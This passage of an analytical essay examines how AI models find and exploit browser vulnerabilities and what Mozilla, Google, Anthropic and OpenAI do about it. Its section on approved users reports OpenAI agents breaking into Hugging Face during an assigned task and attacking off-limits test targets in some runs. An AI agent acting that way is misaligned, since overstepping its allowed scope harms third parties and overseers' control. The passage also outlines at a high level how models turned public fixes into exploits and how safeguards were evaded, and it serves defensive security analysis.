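| Left it unfixed, added a new vulnerability, or both | 53.9% |

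Correct guidance raised the share of complete fixes to only 31%, though the researchers had expected a success rate above 67%. Wrong guidance lowered the share to 15%, which matters for automated pipelines, where one model may give another a mistaken explanation of a bug.

More than a third of the patches in the first two rows were also fragile, meaning they blocked a route to the dangerous code instead of correcting it, as the patch to `removeSlideAt` did. Keith Hoodlet, one of the researchers, told eSecurityPlanet in *1Password Finds AI Security Patches Fail More Than Half the Time* that about 17% remained after filtering out the fragile ones. This is probably 17% of all the patches, since removing a third of 26% leaves about 17%.

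The exact percentages are uncertain because language models did the grading. The model that wrote each patch graded it in a fresh context, the other model graded it too, and the researchers averaged the two grades. flyingpenguin's *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password* (2026), a critical blog post, argues that the results are unreliable because, by the paper's own account, the graders missed most of the defects they were supposed to catch. That is a serious problem for the measurement, but missed defects would inflate the success rate, so they give no reason to think the true rate is much higher than 26%.

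The study is weaker evidence about typical browser bugs, because the researchers deliberately chose hard ones. The fix for Firefox's WebAssembly bug was one line. Google's fixing agents also compare several candidate patches and pass the best to a developer, whereas 1Password counted every patch. 1Password has since acknowledged that its settings, such as cost limits, may have reduced the models' performance.

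However, some browser bugs resemble the six. The proposed fix for the `<object>` bug had three parts in two source files, and a patch with only one of those parts might have stopped the original crash. For bugs like these, 1Password's results are a good reason for someone who knows the code to review each patch.

They also show that writing patches is no longer the expensive part of fixing a bug. An attempt cost $2.11 with GPT-5.5 and $2.81 with Opus 4.8, so at the average success rate a complete fix would cost roughly $8 to $11. But each complete fix would come with about three inadequate patches, and an expert's time to identify the complete one would cost far more than $11.

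### The patch gap

The patch gap is the time between when a fix appears in public source code and when it reaches users. Security researchers call a publicly known vulnerability an N-day, and attackers can still use it against anyone who has not installed the fix. Firefox and Chrome are especially exposed because both are open source. If a developer replaces a plain pointer with a strong one in `nextSlide`, anyone watching the code can see the change and wonder why it was necessary.

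Mozilla used to rely partly on disguising security fixes. Its *Fixing Security Bugs* tells developers not to mention security in the description of a change, and to put the explanation in the private bug report, which usually becomes public after six months and a couple of releases. If they have to run a fix on Mozilla's publicly visible test servers, they can mix it with unrelated work or present it as something else, such as a performance improvement.

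This kind of disguise works best when studying changes is slow. Firefox's developers make a great many changes, and few people have the skill to pick out the ones that reveal vulnerabilities and work out how to exploit them. Xiao and colleagues cite a 2020 analysis by the security company Mandiant, in which attackers took a month or more to exploit 16 of 25 publicly known vulnerabilities.

Claude Mythos Preview was much faster. Xiao and colleagues gave it the 18 fixes to Firefox's JavaScript engine without Mozilla's tests or private reports. It produced its first working exploit in just under an hour and had eight within about 12 hours. Mozilla released the first of those fixes 18 days after it appeared in the source code.

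The experiment made two parts of an attack easier. The researchers told the model which changes were security fixes and how severe the bugs were. They also tested the exploits on the JavaScript engine alone, so the model did not have to get past the browser's sandbox. Mythos Preview was also not generally available, and the best public model in the test, Opus 4.8, built two exploits.

### Epoch AI's attack on six Firefox releases

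Epoch AI's experiment in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) did not have these limitations. It used GLM 5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, also known as Zhipu AI. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai considered the model so capable at finding and exploiting security flaws that it delayed publishing the weights by two weeks to strengthen the model's safety controls. Z.ai released the weights in late August.

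The researchers wanted to imitate an unsophisticated attacker with limited resources. According to KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026), a German report on the experiment, they gave the model a copy of one Firefox version, a few simple tools, and the information that was public on the day of that version's release. They told it to look for fixes that were not yet in the stable release. After that, they gave it no more help, and it had to identify the security fixes and choose which to use.

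An attack succeeded if just visiting a web page let the page read a file from the user's computer and send it to the attacker. That could expose saved passwords, or the cookies that keep a user signed in to websites. GLM 5.3 succeeded against all six Firefox versions that Mozilla released between 17 September and 26 October (156.0, 156.0.1, 157.0, 157.0.1, 158.0 and 158.0.1). It had up to 48 hours for each attempt, and the fastest took 12.

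Each successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing, but the researchers spent more than $100,000 on all the Firefox work, or at least $16,700 for each of the six releases. The total included preliminary tests and a realistic offline environment that kept the model from seeing anything published after the release date. A real attacker would probably spend more than $1,000 on the first attack but less than $16,700, because attacking the current version doesn't require hiding later publications from the model.

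In attacks on the most recent versions, the model used a published fix to gain limited control of the browser, but it needed a separate bug that had not yet been fixed to reach the user's files. KIberblick reports that the model found this bug again by itself in every attempt. The experiment therefore measured the ability to find a new bug as well as to use old ones. Ament and colleagues reported the bug to Mozilla, which fixed it in Firefox 159 on 27 October. They have not shown that the same method works on Firefox 159, and they expect it to be substantially harder there.

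A faster release would still have stopped these attacks, because each needed both bugs. Without the patch gap, the model would have had to find two unknown bugs instead of one. But the hidden bug stayed useful across versions, and new fixes kept revealing other bugs to combine with it. Fixing the hidden bug therefore protected users more than shipping any one of those fixes a few days sooner.

None of the companies providing access to GLM 5.3, including Z.ai, blocked the work. The researchers had described the task as a security exercise, but otherwise behaved as a real attacker would. Better safeguards at these companies would only partly help, because an attacker can download the model and run it privately.

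A similar attempt on Chrome failed after about $100,000 of computing. Ament and colleagues don't treat this as strong evidence that Chrome is safe, because better prompts or a stronger open-weight model might succeed. The failure does show that access to published fixes doesn't guarantee a working attack. It is unclear from this attempt which of Chrome's differences from Firefox made the attack harder, and luck may have played a part.

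### Releasing more often

Chrome and Firefox now release updates more often. *Get features faster with Chrome's two-week release cycle* (Mason and Ravichandran, 2026) reports that Chrome had a new main version every four weeks from 2021 and weekly security updates from 2023. Firefox moved from a four-week cycle to a two-week one on 1 September 2026, and Chrome did the same a week later. Firefox also gets smaller updates between main versions, so both browsers ship updates about every week. In July, Google was testing two security releases a week for Chrome.

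The benefit depends on how long an exploit takes to build:

time left for an attack = patch gap − time to build the exploit.

With the shortest and longest times from Epoch AI's experiment, that gives:

| Patch gap | Exploit built in 12 hours | Exploit built in 48 hours |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 19 days | 18.5 days | 17 days |
| 7 days | 6.5 days | 5 days |
| 3.5 days | 3 days | 1.5 days |

If every fix goes into the next update, the longest wait is 7 days with weekly updates and 3.5 days with two evenly spaced updates a week. Cutting the wait from 19 days to 7 removes most of the attacker's time. However, even two updates a week would not have closed the gap against GLM 5.3, and the table assumes that users restart their browsers immediately.

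The large number of fixes makes it harder to protect users in time. Firefox 159 had 167 security patches, and Arghire reported another 52 in a Chrome update the same week. Each fix protects users once it is released, but before then an attacker may be able to use it to find a bug in the version users are running. An attacker who needs one suitable bug has a better chance of finding it among 167 fixes than among the 20 to 30 that Mozilla used to ship in a month.

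Faster releases also make more work for the volunteers who answer users' questions and translate help pages. Mozilla addressed *Firefox new release cadence and what to expect* (2026) to them. Questions rise by about 30% in the first ten days after a typical release. Those days made up 36% of the old four-week cycle and could make up 71% of the new two-week one, although smaller releases may raise fewer questions. Mozilla warned that burnout is "a real risk" when the quiet periods get shorter. TechSpot reported that Mozilla's Sylvestre Ledru called the schedule an "experiment".

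Two-week releases also leave less time to test each version. *Fresher features, faster fixes* (Mason and Ravichandran, 2026) argues that smaller releases partly offset this because developers can more easily find which change broke something. Companies that can't keep up may use Chrome's slower Extended Stable channel, but Google recommends that they keep most employees on the two-week version because it is more secure. Programs that include a copy of Chromium also have to update more often, or they will leave users with an outdated copy like the one in Discord that Mohan Pedhapati attacked in April.

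Chrome has the same problem with third-party code. It ships about 1,700 such components across its products, and a fix may be public in a component's own project before Chrome includes it. Google has started moving all these components to automatic updates. That shortens the wait but could also bring other developers' mistakes into Chrome faster, so Google plans to check each component for signs of risk.

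### Keeping fixes out of public code

Ament and colleagues recommend that developers keep security fixes private until they are ready to ship. They also advise against publishing fixes at the same time for bugs that an attacker could combine.

Mozilla's rules for keeping security fixes secret make work harder for its open-source contributors. Developers should test a fix on their own computers and avoid the public test servers if possible, which makes it harder to try the fix on every platform. The description of the change leaves out the reason for it, so other contributors have less information about why the code changed. If the test for a bug would reveal too much, the developer holds it back until the fix has been in a release for at least four weeks. Someone has to remember to add the test, and until then a later change could bring the bug back without any test failing.

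Mozilla has relaxed its rules for publishing security fixes. Its *Security Bug Approval Process* states that AI tools can analyse most potential fixes on their own and often work out how to trigger the bug, so the main way to protect users is to ship quickly. Most high-severity fixes used to need approval before a developer could add them to the public code. Mozilla now requires approval only for sandbox escapes, which are bugs in the parent process that a content process can trigger. Developers are also usually allowed to publish a test with the fix.

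This is a sensible cutoff. Delaying every fix would affect hundreds of fixes each month, while the disguise would fool fewer and fewer attackers. Sandbox escapes are rarer, and an attacker who has only a content-process bug still needs one. Mozilla's approvers can ask a developer to add the fix close to the release date, or to publish the test later. For this small group of bugs, Mozilla's process largely follows Epoch AI's advice.

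Even if a fix stayed secret until release day, attackers could then find it by comparing the old and new versions of the program itself. Xiao and colleagues tested this on Windows, whose source code Microsoft does not publish. From 21 fixes, Mythos Preview built eight attacks that gave an ordinary user full control of the system, at an average cost of about $2,000. Hiding a fix in the source code therefore can't protect users who have downloaded a browser update but haven't restarted to apply it.

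### Restarting sooner

People put off restarting a browser because it interrupts their work and they may lose a half-finished form or a long list of tabs. Google is trying to make restarts less disruptive by saving more of this information on the user's computer. Company administrators can set Chrome to remind employees to restart, and eventually to restart without their consent. A forced restart applies the fix by a known date, but someone may lose work.

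Google is also researching what it calls dynamic patching, in which Chrome would replace its background processes one at a time while the browser stays open. For example, it could replace a renderer that has the slideshow bug with a fixed one without the user closing anything. This depends on Chrome being split into many processes, and a small project would struggle to build and test something similar. It would probably help less with sandbox escapes, because the bugs behind those are usually in the browser process, which has to keep running while the others are replaced.

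On a Mac, Chrome usually keeps running after the user closes its last window. Since version 150, it has restarted itself at that point if an update is waiting. The restart updates the browser process too, but it doesn't help users who always leave a window open.

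## Will browsers run out of such bugs before attackers find them?

When Mozilla announced the 271 bugs in April 2026, Firefox's chief technology officer, Bobby Holley, argued that attackers were about to lose their long-standing advantage over browser makers. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* concludes that "the defects are finite" and that defenders can finally find them all.

According to Holley, attackers had the advantage because a browser is too large for its makers to search completely, while an attacker needs only one way in. Browser makers therefore gave up on eliminating exploits and tried to make them so expensive that only attackers with almost unlimited money could afford one, and even they would hesitate to waste it. Fuzzers helped, but they missed many bugs that experts could find by reading the code. An attacker could pay an expert to spend months looking for one such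 bug, but a browser maker couldn't afford to do that for every part of the code.

According to Holley, language models close the gap between the bugs that machines and people can find. Mozilla had seen no category of bug that people can find but Mythos Preview can't. If every bug becomes easy to find, months of expert work give an attacker little advantage. Holley also expects the bugs to run out, because Firefox's design limits how complicated they can be. People designed it in separate parts so that they could reason about each one.

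A model that can find every kind of bug may still miss many individual bugs. But Holley's argument requires only that defenders find nearly all the bugs an attacker could find, and find them first, since a bug that no attacker can find does no harm.

### New bugs keep arriving

A program that nobody changes has a fixed number of bugs, but Firefox's developers change its code every day and add new bugs as they do. Firefox can run out of bugs only if its developers remove them faster than they add them.

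Suppose developers add 20 vulnerabilities a month, and each month's search finds 10% of those present. If the browser starts with 1,000, the first search removes 100 and the total falls. Once it reaches 200, each search removes 20 and developers add another 20, so it stops falling. In general, the number present before each search settles at

remaining bugs = bugs added per month ÷ share found per month.

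If a better model finds 50% of the bugs each month, the number settles at 40. Even if a monthly search found every bug, there would be 20 new ones by the next search. These figures are invented, but they show why a finite number of bugs doesn't have to shrink to zero.

The obvious response is to scan each change before release, which Mozilla planned in May to start doing. Google's scans stopped at least 20 vulnerabilities that month, which shows that the scans work and that new code keeps bringing in bugs. It is unclear how many the scans missed.

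Holley acknowledges in a footnote that as AI does more of the programming, code may become too complicated for people to understand, and bugs may become harder to find at the same rate that models get better at finding them. Mozilla therefore considers it essential to keep critical software understandable to people. Developers will also add three times as many bugs if models let them write three times as much code with the same number of mistakes per line.

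### What an empty search shows

A search that finds no bugs may still have missed some. Ganguly and Menzies write that testing a JavaScript engine exhaustively is infeasible because the engine has too many possible states and paths. Google (2024) described a vulnerability in cJSON, a library for reading a common data format, in a post on fuzzing with AI-written test programs. The vulnerability was in a function that an existing fuzzing program had been written specifically to test.

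A search can miss a bug even when the searcher knows it exists. Marchand (2026), in *Snapshotting our way to CVE-2026-9539*, describes a fuzzer that explores a program's successive states, and explains why the fuzzer did not find a known vulnerability.

An empty search by a language model is evidence too, but its strength depends on how likely the model was to find the bug. Suppose a file has a 50% chance of containing a bug, and several independent runs report nothing. The chance that the bug is there is now:

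| Runs that found nothing | If one run finds such a bug 30% of the time | If one run finds it 0.1% of the time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 41% | 50% |
| 5 | 14% | 50% |
| 10 | 3% | 50% |

Park and Yun's agents rediscovered known V8 bugs in about 30% of attempts, so ten runs that found nothing would be good evidence that no similar bugs remain. Those runs would provide almost no evidence about a bug that the model hardly ever notices. Defenders usually don't know how likely the model is to notice the remaining bugs, because they can measure its success rate only on bugs that somebody has already found.

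### What later models found

In May, Mozilla was pleased with its progress but wrote, "We haven't bottomed on all the latent bugs in Firefox". In November, OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Cyber had found another 81 high-severity vulnerabilities. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Says GPT-6 Cyber Developed 948 Linux Exploits* (2026) quotes Mozilla engineer Brian Grinstead saying that Firefox had entered the year as one of the world's "most hardened and scrutinized codebases". By November, Mozilla had also spent months searching it with frontier models.

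The implications of the 81 bugs for Holley's argument depend on their age. If most are old, the earlier searches missed them, and the next model may well find another batch. If developers introduced most of them after April, the old bugs may be running out, and the main task is to check new code. Mozilla could find out by identifying the change that introduced each bug, which its existing tools can often do.

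Even if the bugs are old, GPT-6 Cyber may have found them for some reason other than being a stronger model. Riley (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber, an Astra model built to keep vulnerability research*, reports that Irregular, a company that tests AI security, found GPT-6 Cyber broadly comparable to the general-purpose GPT-6 Astra, except on long tasks with many steps. Another search with an equally good model might have found many of the 81 bugs.

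Chrome provides similar evidence. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes two previously unknown vulnerabilities that researchers found in V8 with an earlier model, GPT-5.6-Cyber. An attacker could combine them to corrupt memory and escape the V8 sandbox. Google was already running Fuzzilli and Big Sleep on V8.

Attackers were still finding bugs too. BugsToday's *Why V8 Type Confusion Bugs Keep Becoming Chrome Zero-Days* (2026) reported in September that Google had fixed a type confusion in V8 that attackers were already using. BugsToday is a small site, but the report names the vulnerability, CVE-2026-85046, and the Chrome 152 update that fixed it. Google had already fixed more than 1,800 Chrome bugs that year. The attack shows that those fixes had not stopped attackers from exploiting Chrome, though a single case doesn't show that they are finding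 as many bugs as before.

This evidence suggests that one round of searching won't find every bug in a browser. It is weaker evidence against Holley's longer-term prediction, because defenders found nearly all of these bugs and Mozilla and Google could fix them.

### Estimating how many remain

Biologists face a similar problem when they count the fish in a lake. They catch 100 fish, mark them and put them back. If a later catch of 80 fish includes 20 with marks, about a quarter of the fish in the lake are marked, so the lake has about 400. This method, called capture and recapture, also works with two tools that search the same code:

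total ≈ (found by A × found by B) ÷ found by both.

If the tools keep finding the same bugs, there are probably few others. If they rarely agree, many probably remain.

Groß counted 45 V8 vulnerabilities from Big Sleep and 37 from Fuzzilli, and estimated the overlap at 25% from the issue tracker and roughly 60% from separate experiments. The summary of that work doesn't state what these are percentages of. If overlap means the shared fraction of all distinct bugs, and x is the number that both tools found, then

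x ÷ (45 + 37 − x) = 0.25, so x ≈ 16.

The estimated total is then 45 × 37 ÷ 16.4, or about 100. The totals below are illustrative calculations from Groß's counts, not Groß's own measurements.

| What the overlap is a share of | Total if overlap is 25% | Total if overlap is 60% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All distinct bugs found | About 100 | About 54 |
| Big Sleep's 45 | About 148 | About 62 |
| Fuzzilli's 37 | About 180 | About 75 |

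Under the first definition, the two tools together missed about a third of the vulnerabilities if the overlap was 25%, but only about three vulnerabilities if it was 60%. The estimate also depends heavily on the definition.

Both tools checked newly added code over six months, so these totals cover only vulnerabilities in that code, not in the whole of V8. The 60% figure may also not hold for these vulnerabilities, because it comes from a different set of bugs, reported since 2023.

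The formula has a more serious weakness. It assumes that a bug found by one tool is no more likely than any other to be found by the second. Suppose a program has 50 easy bugs, of which each tool finds 80%, and 50 hard bugs, of which each finds 10%:

| | Easy bugs | Hard bugs | All bugs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Actually present | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Found by each tool | 40 | 5 | 45 |
| Found by both | 32 | 0.5 | 32.5 |

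The formula gives 45 × 45 ÷ 32.5, or about 62, when the true total is 100. Both tools find the easy bugs, so their results overlap heavily and it looks as if few bugs remain. Bugs that neither tool can find don't affect the counts. The total of 54 is therefore best read as a minimum.

The 25% figure also has an error in the opposite direction. The issue tracker tends to understate the overlap, which makes the estimated total too high. The counts don't show which error is larger.

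The Firefox results can't support even a rough estimate of this kind, because Mozilla fixed the bugs one model found before the next model started looking. Mozilla could get a better estimate by running two models separately on the same frozen copy of Firefox and comparing what they find. It could keep fixing bugs in the live version meanwhile.

### Searching and rewriting

Developers can change two parts of the earlier formula for remaining bugs. Better searches raise the share of bugs found each month. Safer languages and designs reduce the number that developers add, and can also make old bugs harmless. If developers add 20 bugs a month and searches find 10% of the remaining bugs each month, either halving the number added or doubling the share found lowers the total from 200 to 100.

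Rust is the best-known way to prevent whole classes of bug. Of the twelve Firefox bugs Mozilla published, Rust would probably have prevented the five clear use-after-frees and stopped the out-of-bounds read in the DNS code. It would not have prevented the WebAssembly compiler's incorrect inference, the unchecked NaN or the misplaced trust in wallpaper images. One of the two V8 bugs OpenAI reported was also a compiler mistake. The compiler skipped a check when converting values to integers, and could then wrongly remove an array check.

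Holley makes the same point about Rust, which prevents only certain, though very common, classes of vulnerability, and writes that Mozilla can't stop everything else to rewrite decades of C++. Models that write code well could make rewriting much less work, but somebody would still have to show that the new code displays millions of existing websites correctly. A rewrite would also add new logic bugs. Drescher observes that attention is already shifting to logic bugs as memory-safe languages spread, and these are the hardest bugs to confirm automatically.

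A smaller design change, such as freezing the prototypes in Firefox's parent process, can be a better use of effort than searching for bugs. Mozilla made that change once, but it has to repeat a search whenever the code changes or a better model appears.

Searching for bugs works on the code people are using now, and it can also show developers which parts to redesign. Mozilla, for example, fixed several high-severity bugs in XSLT. When an old component has a group of serious bugs, developers have a good reason to rewrite, confine or remove it instead of waiting for the next model to find more.

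### Who may use the strongest models

Anthropic and OpenAI have tried to give defenders a head start by restricting access to their best models for security work. Anthropic announced its first such program, Project Glasswing, on 7 April 2026. The program gave Claude Mythos Preview to 12 named partners, including Google, Apple and Microsoft, and to about 40 other organisations, according to The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos*. Anthropic also donated $4 million to open-source security groups.

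Restricting access to a model doesn't guarantee that only approved people use it. On the day of the announcement, a group of unauthorised users reached Mythos Preview through another company's systems by guessing the model's web address.

Davison (2026), in *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach*, reported that the partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities by early June. 정 (2026), in *앤트로픽, AI 보안검증 확대⋯전력망·금융망까지*, a Korean news article, gave Anthropic's total for April to July as over 129,000, of which 33,000 were high-risk. These figures cover all kinds of software and count discoveries, not fixes. Anthropic (2026), in an October post on its work for defenders, wrote that Glasswing had not yet reduced cyber risk enough, even though finding vulnerabilities was easier than ever. Experts quoted by Todd, in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard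 Part*, considered fixing vulnerabilities the real bottleneck.

That month, Anthropic merged Glasswing with another program for security professionals. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) explains that the company's generally available models block most security work because the skills that help a defender find a bug also help an attacker exploit it. Approved users can apply for fewer restrictions. OpenAI's Daybreak program has a similar structure.

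| Program and tier | What it allows |
| --- | --- |
| Anthropic, defence | Finding vulnerabilities and monitoring an organisation's security |
| Anthropic, red team | Simulated attacks, except work that could cause large-scale harm |
| Anthropic, specialised | Testing critical systems such as power grids and bank transfers |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Defensive work with general-purpose models and fewer safeguards |
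| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Advanced research, including exploits, with models trained for security |

Glasswing's members moved into Anthropic's specialised tier automatically, and Anthropic and the US government jointly vet new applicants. OpenAI checks applicants' identities, monitors their use and requires individual users to have hardware security keys. Google gives vetted defenders Gemini 4 Argon without the usual restrictions on security work, according to Shao (2026), *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm about AI-driven cyber*.

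The tiers greatly affect what a model will do. In an OpenAI test, GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95% of requests for advanced work such as building exploit chains. The general-purpose model it was built from completed 2%, even with Daybreak Blue access. Much of the difference came from training GPT-5.6-Cyber to refuse less.

OpenAI gave GPT-6 Cyber its highest rating for hacking ability, "Critical", and at first offered it only to selected Daybreak Red customers. GPT-6 Astra had received the same rating in September, so the rating alone doesn't explain the restriction. A more likely reason is that OpenAI trains its Cyber models to accept tasks that Astra would refuse. Riley reports that, despite this rating, neither model got past the fully hardened targets in OpenAI's own tests.

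Approved users can also lose control of a model. In July, agents in OpenAI's test environments broke into the AI company Hugging Face while working on an assigned task. OpenAI then built a test that surrounds a difficult task with easy targets the model must leave alone. GPT-5.6-Cyber attacked those targets in 5.51% of runs and GPT-6 Cyber in 0.07%. When GPT-6 Cyber also had safety instructions, it attacked them in no runs.

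### How long a head start lasts

OpenAI describes the period before attackers get equally good models as a narrowing window for defenders. How much this head start helps depends on how many bugs developers can fix before it ends. Suppose a new model can find 600 unknown vulnerabilities in a browser, and the browser's developers can fix 150 a month. They can fix all 600 with a four-month head start, but a two-month head start leaves 300 for attackers to find. A small project with 600 bugs and only enough people to fix 10 a month would still have 560 left after four months.

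Browser makers are in a good position to use such a lead. They have large teams, and their updates reach most users automatically.

The lead was short, however. Z.ai released the open-weight GLM 5.3 less than five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and Epoch AI then used it to attack six successive versions of Firefox. Developers can train open-weight models to refuse harmful requests, but people who download them can remove that training, and access programs cannot revoke the downloaded copies. The Hacker News' *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber After AI Helps Find 81 Firefox Flaws* (2026) describes growing abuse of models with this training removed.

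Attackers don't automatically gain the advantage when they get a model as good as the defenders', because the defenders have already searched the code with theirs. Suppose a browser has 1,000 bugs, and each run of the model over the code has a 30% chance of finding each of 500 of them and a 0.1% chance of finding each of the other 500. Defenders run the model 20 times and fix everything it finds, and then attackers run the same model 20 times.

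| | Easier bugs | Harder bugs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Present at the start | 500 | 500 |
| Left after the defenders' 20 runs | Fewer than 1 | About 490 |
| Found by the attackers' 20 runs | Fewer than 1 | About 10 |

The defenders have removed almost every easier bug, as Holley predicts. But the attackers still find about ten of the harder ones, and the defenders are unlikely to have found the same ten. Those ten might not include every part of an exploit chain, and sandboxes and other structural defences help most in that case. If attackers got a model that found each of the harder bugs 30% of the time, before the defenders had used it, they could find nearly all 490 of them.

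Browsers are therefore unlikely to run out of these bugs, but attackers may run short of bugs they can afford to find. For that to happen, defenders have to run each new model before attackers do, run it many times, and fix the bugs it finds before a similar model becomes public. Defenders did run the new models first in 2026, but the events of that autumn suggest they had little time to spare.

Most other software has a weaker defence. In *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk*, O'Shei (2026) argues that restricted access protects companies that can afford it, while the independent maintainers whose code they depend on have to cope with the discoveries. O'Shei overstates the case in claiming that finding a flaw takes exactly the same reasoning as exploiting it, since Claude Opus 4.6 was good at finding flaws but poor at exploiting them. The concern about maintainers is still reasonable,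 and it also applies to browsers, because Chrome alone includes about 1,700 components from other projects.

Anthropic now offers free scans to open-source projects, and OpenAI's *Daybreak* advertises $1 billion in credits for defenders. Both make it cheaper to find bugs and draft fixes, but a volunteer who has 570 fixes to review and can review ten a month will still need help reviewing the rest.
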